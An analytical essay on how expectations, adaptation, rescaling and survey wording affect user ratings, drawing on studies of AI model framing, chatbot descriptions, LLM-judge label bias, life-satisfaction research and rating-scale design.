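The equation from the previous section shows why changes in ratings are a poor guide here. In it, one extra point of expectation e changes the final rating r by c − d, where c is the strength of assimilation and d is the weight of the gap between quality q and expectation. If we treat the rating before use as e and subtract it, the change is

r − e = a + (b + d)q + (c − d − 1)e

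An extra point of expectation therefore lowers the change whenever c − d is less than 1, even if c is larger than d and the extra point raises the final rating. Morabito and colleagues found that the further a description overstated the model, the more its ratings fell, with the model's real tier held constant. We would expect this result whether overselling raises or lowers the final rating.

The share of the initial gap that remains is c − d. It is 0.25 in the first invented example and about −0.2 in the second. If Morabito and colleagues are right that the gap narrowed without closing, the true value is between 0 and 1, and assimilation was the stronger effect.

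The groups also used different models. The design doesn't allow underselling a bottom-tier model or overselling a top-tier one, so undersold users had only middle or top models and oversold users had only bottom or middle ones. Better models could have raised the undersold group's ratings regardless of what users read on the page, so their improvement is weaker evidence that framing had an effect. A lasting lead for the oversold group would be stronger evidence, because that group used weaker models.

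It is also unclear when people gave their first ratings. According to the paper's description of the procedure, they did so before seeing the landing page, but according to its abstract and its interpretation of the results, they did so afterwards. If people gave their first ratings before the treatment, subtracting these from the final ratings is sound because it removes differences that arose by chance, but otherwise it removes part of the effect under study. Chance alone would produce a starting gap as large as the one in perceived intelligence in fewer than one in 1,000 experiments, so the description of the procedure probably has the steps in the wrong order. If so, we should use the final ratings without subtracting the first ones.

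### Did people rate the pitch?

The paper's title is based largely on what predicted the change in people's ratings. Two things did so much better than the quality of their work: whether the model had met their expectations, and an increase in their confidence that they could do the tasks with it. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a change of −0.01 standard deviations in usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 in perceived intelligence, neither clearly different from zero. The corresponding figures were 0.47 and 0.50 for met expectations, and 0.47 and 0.36 for increased confidence.

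The result for expectations is less informative than it looks. After each task, people reported whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. Someone whose opinion of a model has risen will tend to say it exceeded their expectations, so the predictor and the outcome measure nearly the same thing. Schiebler raised a similar doubt about older studies of disconfirmation. Morabito and colleagues reply that people gave the two answers at different times and on different scales. This helps, but a person who enjoyed the session would still give higher answers to both.

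The result for quality is more interesting, though the measure of quality is rough. GPT-5's grades correlated at only 0.30 with the average grades of three human raters, about the same as the raters did with one another. Noise of this kind hides real relationships, although the grades did distinguish weak models from strong ones. Each participant also used only one model, so they had little basis for judging whether their acronyms were good. People's opinions seem to have followed the graded quality of their work loosely at best, but "Rating the pitch, not the product" makes a stronger claim.

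The design limits the conclusions in other ways. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the acronyms last. Undersold users were more likely than the others to report that the model had exceeded their expectations on the acronym task, but there was no clear difference on the first two. The reason could be that the acronym task was the most open-ended, that effects build up over a session, or that undersold users had better models. The paper does not correct its p-values for the number of tests, and relies on finding the same pattern on two rating scales. The same people filled in both, so the second scale is only a partial check. The experiment also lasted a single session, whereas people form a settled view of a product over weeks or months.

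### A travel assistant described as a toddler

Khadpe and colleagues avoided differences between AI models by hiring five customer-support workers to play a travel-booking chatbot, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Participants planned a trip from Montreal by typing to what they thought was an AI. Beforehand, four groups read that the bot was "modeled after" either a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, with a different description for each group. A fifth group read no such description. The workers did not know which description a participant had seen. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, leaving 140 for analysis.

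The low-competence descriptions (toddler and teenager) lowered expectations but raised the ratings after use. All of these scales run from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate after use | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The paper reports the ratings after use, so the change-score problem does not arise. The low-competence group improved more and also finished higher. Dividing the difference in ratings (−0.44) by the difference in expectations (0.69) gives a value of about −0.64 for c − d in the equation.

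Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between expectations and experience, and suggest that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expected to be competent. But the average rating also rose with use in the high-competence group, from 3.10 to 3.58, so even people who expected a professional were pleasantly surprised on average. The result therefore seems to reflect how pleasantly surprised people were, rather than disappointment.

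The effect may also depend heavily on the word "toddler". In a second experiment, Khadpe and colleagues compared five descriptions of increasing competence, with about 20 people each. Intention to adopt averaged 4.42 for the "toddler", 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for a "trained professional". The toddler scored significantly higher than each of these three, but no other differences were significant. Desire to cooperate did not fall steadily with competence either, and the "middle schooler" had the lowest average at 3.52. The idea of a toddler booking flights is funny and charming, which may have raised the ratings along with the pleasant surprise. The groups were too small to show whether a more ordinary modest description has any benefit.

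People were more willing to cooperate with a bot described in warm terms (4.23 against 3.85) and used more words with it, whereas higher expectations of competence went with a worse response in the same experiment. The warm description had no significant effect, however, on intention to adopt the bot or on ratings of how warm it had been.

All of these participants had agreed to use the bot in return for payment. In a third experiment, 80 other people rated how likely they would be to try it, without using it. Interest averaged 2.95 for the high-competence descriptions and 1.5 for the low-competence ones. The warm professional scored highest of the four descriptions, at 3.35, and the toddler scored 1.63. A company that called its assistant a toddler might therefore get excellent ratings but attract very few users. Those users would also be unusual, since the description would have put most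 people off, so the ratings from the first experiment are not a good forecast of how such a product would be rated on the market.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, advertising high competence and then lowering expectations once the conversation begins, for example by having the bot mention that it is still learning. This would attract people with a high promise and have them judge the product against a lower one, so it is closer to deliberate underselling than to an honest forecast.

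### Telling users about errors

True descriptions of an AI system can also change what people expect of it. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested an email assistant that highlighted requests for meetings and was right only half the time. People in a preliminary test had expected it to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers tried three ways of preparing users: stating the accuracy, showing examples of how the assistant decided, and providing a slider to make it flag more or fewer messages. In a first study, stating the accuracy lowered expectations by 11.5 percentage points compared with the groups that did not see the figure, though people who saw it still expected more than 50%.

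The second study had 400 participants, of whom 325 passed the attention checks, and used two versions of the assistant. Both made ten errors in 20 emails. One version missed eight requests and raised two false alarms, while the other missed two requests and raised eight false alarms. People were much less happy with the version that missed more requests. Kocielnik and colleagues think this is because ignoring a false alarm takes less effort than finding a missed request and scheduling the meeting by hand.

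Preparation helped only with the disliked version. With that version, acceptance, averaged over five questions such as whether people would use or recommend the assistant, was 5.23 on a seven-point scale with preparation and 4.56 without it. Satisfaction was 4.43 with preparation and 3.86 without it. With the other version, prepared users reported lower acceptance than unprepared users (5.57 against 6.02), but they had also started lower, and acceptance fell by practically the same amount in both groups (0.09 and 0.05). Subtracting the starting level is reasonable here because people gave their first ratings before the preparation, which probably wasn't the case in the landing-page experiment.

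The results are decent evidence that a short introduction can soften a disappointment, but it is less clear that lower expectations were the reason. Of the three methods, the slider had the strongest effect on acceptance, the accuracy figure had a weaker effect that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the examples had no significant effect. The first study had found that the slider made people feel more in control. In the second, the assistant's errors depended on which version the researchers had randomly assigned, so the slider seems to have given people only the feeling of control. Each method had fewer than 25 users in the relevant comparison, and the differences between the methods were not significant.

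Michalco, Simonsen and Hornbæk's *An Exploration of the Relation Between Expectations and User Experience* (2015) reports two experiments with a simple online game that had no AI in it. Participants read either a neutral review or one written to influence them, then played the game and rated it. When the game was consistent with their expectations, ratings moved towards those expectations (assimilation). When it was not, ratings moved away from them (contrast), and by more when the gap was larger. Both effects can therefore occur with the same kind of product and cue.

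### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What set the expectation | Result after use |
|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | Model name and capability scores | Higher expectations, higher ratings, according to the paper |
| Khadpe and colleagues, competence | Metaphor | Higher expectations, lower ratings |
| Khadpe and colleagues, warmth | Metaphor | Higher expectations, more desire to cooperate |
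| Kocielnik and colleagues | Accuracy figure, examples or slider | Preparation raised acceptance of the disliked version only |
| Michalco and colleagues | Review | Assimilation if the game fitted expectations, contrast if not |

One possible explanation is how far the description was from the experience. If people overlook small gaps and exaggerate large ones, as the game experiments suggest, modest overselling should help and extreme descriptions should backfire. On five-point scales of usefulness or usability, the metaphors moved expectations by 0.69 points and the landing page by only 0.25. People can easily mistake GPT-4 for GPT-3.5, but they would struggle to keep believing that a competent travel agent is like a toddler. Khadpe and colleagues' second experiment varied the distance and found no sign of assimilation among the milder descriptions, but the experiment was too small to rule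 out assimilation. Morabito and colleagues also varied the distance, by one tier or two, but analysed only the change in ratings.

The system's performance should also matter, but it doesn't explain the difference between these two studies. If falling short of expectations lowers satisfaction more than exceeding them raises it, high expectations should do the most harm when the product is poor. Kocielnik and colleagues' results fit this. But the travel assistant was as capable as the humans operating it and exceeded even the high expectations, while the oversold language models fell short of theirs. By that reasoning, overselling should have done more harm in the landing-page experiment, but the reported results show the opposite. Khadpe and colleagues did not vary the assistant's performance and list this as future work.

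The choice of questions may explain some of the gap between the studies, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Morabito and colleagues found their largest initial difference in perceived intelligence, which Khadpe and colleagues did not measure after use. However, both studies asked whether the system was easy to use, in almost the same words.

People may also have found the travel assistant easier to judge than the language models, because a traveller can see whether a bot has found a hotel with breakfast and wifi, but it is harder to know whether a job application is persuasive. If they did, Habel and colleagues' idea that people rely on expectations when they cannot evaluate a service would predict contrast for the travel bot and assimilation for the language models. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) provides indirect support. Participants saw one of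 several invented classifiers, three of which were right 73% of the time. They thought a classifier was less accurate when it made mistakes on easy cases than when it made them on cases that humans also found hard. An error that people don't recognise can't contradict their expectations. But the study did not vary expectations, and none of the AI experiments randomly varied how easy the output was to judge.

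How certain a description sounds may also affect whether it leads to assimilation or contrast. Zellner and colleagues found assimilation when a label on food or drink conveyed certainty, and a page of benchmark scores probably sounds more certain than a metaphor. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a high stated accuracy raised people's trust in a system, but the effect shrank once they experienced a lower accuracy. This resembles the partial persistence that Morabito and colleagues report. *Effect of expectation on affective quality perception* proposes that the result depends on whether people consciously notice the discrepancy. *What You Expect is What You Get* cites laboratory work from 1989 in which judging an experience in fine detail led to contrast. No experiment described here compared confident and tentative descriptions of the same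 AI system.

Some of the effect may be on the ratings people give and not on how satisfied they are. *What You Expect is What You Get* points out that earlier laboratory research did not control for demand effects, which can look like assimilation. Ratings alone can't rule out demand effects, but offering people a real choice might, such as whether to keep the model or switch to another for the next paid task.

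### Ratings given with the model's name in view

A model's name carries a reputation, so showing it to raters can have the same kind of effect as the landing page. Suppose people rate two models, 1 and 2, and the weights in the equation are the same for both. The difference between the ratings is

r₁ − r₂ = (b + d)(q₁ − q₂) + (c − d)(e₁ − e₂)

The first term reflects quality and the second reputation. Suppose an unknown model is 0.5 points better than a famous one, people expect the famous one to be 2 points better, and b + d is 0.8. With the names hidden, expectations are equal and the unknown model is rated 0.4 points higher. With the names visible, the famous model is rated 0.1 points higher if c − d is 0.25. If c − d is −0.25, the unknown model is rated 0.9 points higher, because the higher expectations lower the famous model's rating. The bias can therefore go in either direction, and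 nobody can correct for it without knowing the sign of c − d for the task and audience in question.

Morabito and colleagues stretch their findings when they apply them to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Their participants each used one model and never compared two, and Chatbot Arena hides the names until after the vote. They do note that hiding names works only if people can't recognise a model from its output, which a fan who knows its style well may be able to do. The findings apply more directly to ratings inside an app, satisfaction surveys after a heavily advertised launch, and side-by-side tests that display the names.

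Some researchers already treat model names as a source of error. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) asked people to bid money for texts by four leading models, and labelled the models A to D to keep brand effects out of the bids. This was sensible, but it means we can't tell from the bids how large the brand effects would have been.

Most evidence that people respond to labels comes from labels broader than model names. Eye-tracking data in *Label Effects* (2026) indicate that people rely heavily on whether a text is labelled as written by a human or an AI when they judge how far to trust it. Morabito and colleagues also cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that people rated text lower when it was labelled as AI-generated, regardless of its quality. In *From Expectation to Evaluation* (2026), Sun, Dillion and colleagues group source labels with signs of expertise as "expectation cues" that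 can bias human judgement, and examine whether language models have the same bias.

Researchers have tested the effect of model names more directly on AI judges, which developers often use as a cheap substitute for human raters. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's texts with no names, true names and false names attached. Gemini chose the text labelled as Claude's 11.32% of the time at first and 51.35% of the time when the labels were false. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues that when real names are used, researchers can't tell whether a judge prefers its own output or is influenced by a model's reputation. This is a problem for research on self-preference, but either effect would distort a comparison between models.

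Names made much less difference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Eight AI judges ranked answers to the same 200 medical questions, once with the names hidden and once with them shown. With names hidden, the judges' bias towards their own answers was 1.240 places in the ranking. Showing the names reduced it by 0.094 places, or about 8%, so most of the bias evidently came from the answers themselves. However, the study measured how much judges favoured their own model, and a judge without that bias could still favour a famous competitor.

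We can't infer from either result how human voters would behave. Researchers could test this directly by showing the same pairs of answers to three randomly chosen groups of people, one with the true model names, one with no names and one with the names swapped. If they also asked what people expected of each model, they could estimate c − d for that task from the difference between the true and swapped conditions. None of the studies described here has run this test on people.

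## Adaptation and rescaling over repeated ratings

Most experiments on expectations collect one rating after one short experience. Someone who rates the same product every month has a different reference point each time, because each month changes what they expect of the next. A lasting improvement can therefore raise their ratings only temporarily. They may have stopped enjoying it, or they may enjoy it as much as ever but rate the product more strictly.

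### The hedonic treadmill

The idea of hedonic adaptation, also called the hedonic treadmill, goes back to Brickman and Campbell's *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (1971). They argued that people judge their circumstances against what they had before and what similar people have. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well Being* gives the example of a monthly salary, which pleases someone if it is higher than last year's but disappoints them if their co-workers earn more. Once people get used to a higher salary, they no longer see it as a gain.

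In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a control group. Their average answers, on scales from 0 to 5, were:

| Group | People | Past happiness | Present happiness | Pleasure in everyday activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 22 | 3.32 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 4.41 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

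The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and they took less pleasure in things like talking with a friend. The accident victims were significantly less happy than the controls, as Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, but the study is often misquoted as showing that victims recover completely. Brickman and his colleagues were surprised that the victims' average was still above the middle of the scale. The groups were very small, and nobody had measured their happiness before the win or the accident, so the study could not show how anyone adapted over time.

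Later studies did follow people over time and found that adaptation is often incomplete. Richard Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans and found that life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs, then partly recovered, but on average did not return to its old level even after they found work again. In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon kept the idea of adaptation but revised the model so that people return to a level that is not neutral, differs from person to person, and can change.

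In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched controls, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The survey asked separately how happy people were and how satisfied they were with their lives "nowadays" (SOFI, *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*). Satisfaction with personal finances seems to explain much of the lasting effect, so some winners may think of their bank balance when they assess their lives but not feel much happier from day to day. The hedonic treadmill may therefore apply more to people's feelings than to how they evaluate their lives.

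### Fading feelings or a stricter scale

The accident victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, while the controls rated theirs at 3.32. The victims may have idealised their old lives, or the accident may have changed what they meant by a given number. If their use of the numbers changed, their rating of 2.96 for present happiness is not on the same scale as the controls' 3.82 either.

Fabian, in *Adaptation or Scale-Norming?*, argues that researchers usually take such ratings at face value. When a rating returns to its old level after a shock, they conclude that the person has adapted, but the person may instead have started using the scale differently. Prati and Senik express the two possibilities as equations. With q for a person's circumstances and s for the standard they judge them by, they are roughly

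adaptation: r = f(h(q, s))

rescaling: r = f(h(q), s)

where h is how satisfied the person feels and f turns that feeling into a number. In the first equation, a higher standard makes people feel less satisfied. In the second, they feel the same but need to feel better before they will give an 8.

Suppose a person reports their satisfaction as 5 + q − s, where q is the quality of their circumstances and s is their standard. If q rises from 5 to 7 while s rises from 3 to 5, they report 7 both times. These scores are consistent with either adaptation or rescaling. If the person has adapted, their feeling is q − s, which stays at 2. If they have rescaled, their feeling is q, which rises from 5 to 7, and they subtract the standard only when choosing a number.

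Researchers have tried to separate the two with the "then-test", in which a person says today how satisfied they were a year ago. Researchers then compare this answer with the rating the person gave at the time. The person in the example would now rate last year at 5 + 5 − 5 = 5, although they gave it 7 at the time. If they remember the old feeling correctly, the two-point gap measures how far the scale has moved.

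But a person who had adapted could give the same answer. The economist Richard Easterlin thought that people asked about the past recall their old circumstances and judge them by today's standards. Someone who remembers a small flat and a low salary, and imagines how those would feel now, also says 5. The gap is evidence that the standard has changed, but not that the change affected only the answer. Memory error may also explain part of the gap.

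In another method, people repeatedly rate the life of an invented person, described in the same words each time. If the rating falls, people's standards have presumably risen. This method doesn't rely on memory, but people may read the description differently as their own lives change, and a lower rating of the invented person's life doesn't show what has happened to the rater's own feelings. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) reports that studies using this method typically find modest rescaling.

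Researchers can also ask people directly whether they rescale. In an American survey by Prati and Senik, most respondents thought that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed at least somewhat. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used long interviews to examine how people arrive at their answers, and concluded in *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* that the usual assumptions about the scales are too simple. These findings are strong evidence that some people rescale. They are less useful for estimating how much of a flat trend rescaling explains, because people may not know how their standards have changed.

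Ratings still contain a good deal of information. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from three countries over four decades. A single rating was a better predictor of whether people would later leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood than a combined set of economic and social variables. The relationship had a similar form across the data, which would be strange if people used the scales at random.

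But a stable link between ratings and actions does not show that the scale has stayed the same. In a forum post he later withdrew, Harrison argued that rescaling should weaken the link over time, and found that it had not weakened. A commenter on *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* replied with an example in which rescaling strengthens the link. Suppose the probability of divorce is 0.40 minus 0.01 for each unit of true satisfaction. If each rating point comes to stand for two units of satisfaction instead of one, each point lowers the probability by 2 percentage points instead of 1. Harrison accepted that stretching the scale could strengthen or weaken the link, but he still took the link's stability as weak evidence against a shift of the whole scale.

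### The dispute over national happiness

The choice between adaptation and rescaling matters most for the Easterlin paradox. Richer people and people in richer countries report higher satisfaction at any given time, but decades of economic growth don't seem to raise a country's average. Easterlin argued that people feel no better because their standards rise with their incomes. Prati and Senik examine the alternative, that Americans have come to feel better while rating their satisfaction more strictly.

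Prati and Senik assembled American surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people to rate their current lives and their lives five years earlier on a ladder from 0 to 10. The average rating of current life was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, but people in 1964 rated their lives five years earlier at only 5.92. To allow for memory error, Prati and Senik interviewed other Americans twice, two weeks apart, a period too short for much rescaling. People remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported. Subtracting this from the gap of 0.66 between 6.58 and 5.92 leaves 0.54. If the whole scale had moved up by that amount, a 1964 answer of 6.81 would equal 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

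Adding up such corrections over half a century implies that satisfaction roughly doubled if the whole scale moved up, and grew about 2.5 times if only the top moved up while the bottom stayed fixed. In the second case, the average American in 2008 would have been at 17.2 on the 1959 ten-step ladder.

Those figures depend heavily on the memory correction, because any error in it is repeated at every step. Prati and Senik assume that the bias is the same over five years as over two weeks. They tested a version of this by asking people in Britain about their past incomes, and found the same average error after one year as after two, but people can recall a salary more objectively than a feeling. Satisfaction still rises in their calculations if the bias is 0.6 points. Based on the averages they report, the bias would have to be about 0.7 or 0.8 to remove the rise if the whole scale moved. This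 is much more than the 0.12 they measured, but a similar two-week study in South Africa found a bias of about 0.45, so the figure differs between samples.

The correction can also lower scores. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but they remembered 2018 as much better than they had rated it. Prati and Senik estimate that true satisfaction fell by almost two points. In Germany and France, reported satisfaction did not fall in 2020, during the pandemic, but corrected satisfaction did. A general habit of remembering the past as worse than it was can't explain the Ukrainian result, because it would have made Ukrainians remember 2018 as worse, not better. Easterlin's account of memory can explain it, since Ukrainians asked in 2023 about life before the invasion would naturally think of peace.

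Prati and Senik also checked their measure against life events in a British panel. The events explained 2.8% of the variation in changes in reported satisfaction, but 10% to 11% of the variation in the corrected changes. The corrected measure also agreed better with people's own view of whether they had become more satisfied over the year. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, because when the whole scale is assumed to move, the corrected change is just a person's current rating minus the rating they now give last year, apart from the constant for memory. Someone who has been promoted may rate last year lower because they think a promotion ought to have made them happier, and they will then also say that life has improved.

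Harrison's method does not rely on people's memories. If each point on the scale now stands for more satisfaction than it used to, losing a job should lower ratings by fewer points than it once did. In about 650,000 observations from Germany between 1991 and 2022, the average effect of five major life events on ratings shrank by about 35%. If the events still hurt or please people as much as before, a rating point now stands for about 1.5 times (1 / 0.65) as much satisfaction. But unemployment may really have become easier to bear. Harrison adjusts for people's age and for how common each event is in their region, which rules out some other explanations but cannot show that the events affect people as much as they used to.

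By contrast, O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, explains the flat trends by adaptation, comparison with others, and harmful side effects of growth such as pollution. He rejects the idea that reported happiness is bound to stagnate. It rose over long periods in most countries, though not clearly faster in those with faster economic growth. O'Connor thinks full employment and social safety nets raise happiness more reliably than growth does. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which standards always catch up completely, whether they affect people's feelings or only their answers.

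Prati and Senik write that both explanations can be true, and that they have worked out what rescaling would imply but have not estimated its share. Their reading seems right. Some rescaling probably occurs, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### A model of repeated ratings

A simple model is enough to show what a moving standard does to a series of ratings. Suppose a customer rates a product after each use, and

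r = b + k(q − e)

where q and e are quality and expectation, as before. In this model b is the rating they give when the product is just what they expected, and k is the weight of the gap. After each use, the expectation moves part of the way towards the quality:

e(next) = e + α(q − e)

The fraction α lies between 0 and 1. A customer with an α of 0.2 closes a fifth of the gap each time.

If quality stays constant, the gap after each use is (1 − α) times the gap before it. Starting with an expectation one point lower therefore adds k to the first rating, k(1 − α) to the second, k(1 − α)² to the third, and so on. The total is

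k[1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = k/α

With k = 1 and α = 0.2, the lower start adds 1 point to the first rating, 0.8 to the second, 0.64 to the third and so on, for a total of 5 points. About 4.5 of these come in the first ten ratings, and later ratings gain little. The average over ten ratings rises by 0.45, but the average over 100 rises by only 0.05, with no change in the quality the customer receives.

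The same reasoning works when quality changes. By the updating rule, q − e equals the change in expectation divided by α. When we add up the ratings, the intermediate expectations cancel, so that

total rating above b = k(final e − starting e)/α

for any sequence of good and bad experiences. In this model, a series of ratings gains only from the distance that expectations travel.

### One improvement or several

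Suppose a developer has an improvement worth four points of quality, and customers expect the old quality. It can release all of it at once, or release one point before each of the 1st, 6th, 11th and 16th uses. Over 20 uses, with k = 1 and α = 0.2, the results are:

| Average gain | All at once | In four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, all 20 uses | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Rating, all 20 uses | 0.99 | 0.88 |
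| Rating, last five uses | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Holding back most of the improvement deprives customers of more than a third of the benefit but lowers the average rating gain by only about a tenth. If the developer looks only at recent ratings, which are all that many dashboards show, the slow release looks far better. A developer that raised quality by 0.2 points before every use could keep ratings a full point above b for as long as the increases continued. Once the increases stopped, ratings would sink back to b, even though the product would be at its best.

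If e stands for adaptation, the steps at least give customers some fresh pleasure later in return for the delay. If it stands only for rescaling, their satisfaction follows the quality itself, and the slow release leaves them worse off at every use until the last step arrives.

Developers can also have innocent reasons to release things in stages, since testing takes time and customers may struggle to learn everything at once. In the model, though, releasing in stages without such a reason would barely lower a developer's ratings.

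### A deliberately poor start

Telling customers to expect less lowers only their starting expectation, while giving them a worse product at first also lowers the quality they receive. In this model, starting with a worse product doesn't increase the total of the ratings. Suppose customers expect a quality of 6, and a developer supplies 5 for the first five uses and 6 from then on. The first five ratings lose 3.36 points in total. By then the expectation has fallen to about 5.33, so a quality of 6 exceeds it, and later ratings gain 3.36 points in total. Supplying 6 from the beginning would have produced the same total and given customers the better product for five more uses.

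The poor start raises the average rating only if someone leaves out the early ratings. If a new manager arrives after the fifth use, or a site resets its scores when a new version comes out, the next ten ratings average 0.3 points above b, and people who look only at that period will see a success. If the poor start loses customers for good, the remaining ratings may be even higher because fewer people are giving them.

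The order of experiences matters in the same way. If five uses have qualities of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, in that order, and the starting expectation is 6, the average rating is 0.29 points above b. If the same five uses come in the opposite order, the average is 0.29 points below b.

### How far the evidence supports the model

The model's least realistic assumption is that standards catch up completely, which implies that a superb product and a mediocre one both settle at b after enough ratings. The lasting effects of lottery wealth and unemployment contradict this, as does the strong correlation between a product's performance and satisfaction in Schiebler's meta-analysis. Adding a term mq, for the part of quality that people never get used to, corrects this. With m = 0.2, the advantage of releasing everything at once, measured over the 20 uses, rises from 0.11 to 0.41 points, though the slow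 release still scores higher over the last five.

The model also leaves out assimilation. If assimilation has strength c, the total gain from a lower start becomes (k − c)/α. Schiebler's results suggest that assimilation is slightly stronger on average than the comparison with expectations. If so, k − c is negative and a low start lowers ratings while the low expectation lasts. The five-point gain therefore applies only to products for which the comparison outweighs assimilation.

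Weighting gains and losses equally is another simplification. If a shortfall counts twice as much as an equal surprise, the poor start loses 6.72 points and recovers only 3.36, so it becomes a bad idea even for a developer that cares only about ratings. If each extra point of surprise matters less than the one before, as prospect theory assumes, small steps earn more in total. For example, if ratings follow the square root of the gap, four widely spaced steps of one point earn twice as much as a single step of four. A five-star limit has a similar effect, because a customer who usually gives four stars can add only one more, however large the improvement.

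Research on economic growth gives some support for the heavier weight on losses. O'Connor describes happiness falling in recessions and recovering with the economy, but not rising further afterwards, and cites work by De Neve and colleagues that found an asymmetry between good and bad years. But the German unemployment figures that Prati and Senik report are close to symmetrical. Losing a job lowered reported satisfaction by 0.84 points and leaving unemployment raised it by 0.92, although the people who found work were not all the same people who had lost it.

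Older psychological work supports the model's claim about order. George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman found in 1991 that most people preferred a rising series of wages to a falling one with the same total, even though the falling one paid more money sooner. In the same year, Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson reported that satisfaction with an outcome depended partly on how fast it was improving. But people can prefer rising wages for other reasons, such as not trusting themselves to save, and people who give endings extra weight in memory would also favour an improving series. Neither study had customers rate one product repeatedly while the researchers varied the timing of its improvements, which is needed to estimate α and k for a real service.

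## How the question and the request are worded

A business can raise its ratings by rewording the question, even if quality and customers' expectations stay the same. New wording can change what people take a number to mean, or what they have in mind when they choose it. It can also show them which answer the business wants.

### The numbers and words on the scale

In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. They answered on a ladder with 11 rungs, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The rungs were numbered 0 to 10 for some, chosen at random, and −5 to +5 for the others. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report that 34% of the first group chose a number from 0 to 5, while only 13% of the second chose from the matching rungs, −5 to 0. With both scales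 converted to 0 to 10, the first group averaged 6.4 and the second 7.3.

The top rung contributed very little to this difference, as 3% chose it on the first scale and 4% on the second. The share choosing the rungs numbered 7 and 8, or +2 and +3, rose much more, from 40% to 58%. A company that reports only its share of perfect scores would therefore gain almost nothing by switching scales, but one that reports its average might gain nearly a point.

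Schwarz and colleagues think people use the numbers to work out what the words mean. "Not at all successful" could describe a life without notable successes or a life full of failures. It suggests the absence of success when it appears next to a 0 and failure when it appears next to a −5. Someone with no great successes or failures is close to the bottom of the scale on the first reading but well above it on the second.

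People might also dislike giving themselves a negative number. To check, the researchers gave 101 students an anonymous questionnaire in which half rated themselves and half rated their parents. If vanity were the main reason, the effect should have been weaker for parents, but it was about as strong. In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's answer to a question about satisfaction with their health and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 1.0 visits if the answer was 1 on the 0 to 10 scale, and 2.2 if it was the equivalent answer, −4, on the −5 to 5 scale. The sample was tiny, but the students had no reason to flatter a stranger, so the result supports the idea that the numbers changed the meaning of the scale.

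A follow-up study, *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (Schwarz et al., 1994), found that people rated politicians more favourably on a scale from −5 to +5 than on one from 0 to 10. This happened by telephone as well as by mail, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the numbers in print.

The right scale depends on what is being measured. Schwarz and colleagues advise using negative numbers if the thing being measured has an opposite, and starting from zero if it can only be present or absent. Satisfaction has an opposite, so a company with a good reason to use a −5 to +5 scale isn't cheating. But converting the new scores to the old scale and announcing an improvement would be misleading.

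The labels at the ends of a scale also matter. Pollack, Friedman and Presby found in 1990 that a scale running from "terrible" to "superior" produced different results from one running from "very bad" to "very good", apparently because people avoid extreme words. A designer could exploit this by labelling the lowest answer "terrible" and the highest "good", which would discourage low ratings more than high ones. Labelling every point leaves less to guesswork, but *Should I Label All Scale Points or Just the End Points* notes that people still differ over what labels like "somewhat favor" mean. A picture can also influence answers. According to *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, the ladder in a widely used question about life satisfaction prompts people to think about status and money, which they might otherwise have given less weight.

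A list of options can also be lopsided. Many questionnaires offer "excellent, very good, good, fair, poor", which has three kinds of praise and only one clear complaint. A customer who found the service middling and picks the middle option has called it "good", and counts as satisfied if the company reports the share of customers who answered "good or better". The American happiness survey mentioned earlier has the same problem, because its lowest answer is "not too happy" and a miserable person has no way to say so.

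Defaults work differently because they affect people who make no choice. Suppose a form opens with five stars already selected, and 20% of people submit it without changing anything. If everyone else gives an average of 3.8 stars, the published average is 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.04. The unchanged forms raise the company's score by almost a quarter of a star, though they give it no information about how satisfied those people were.

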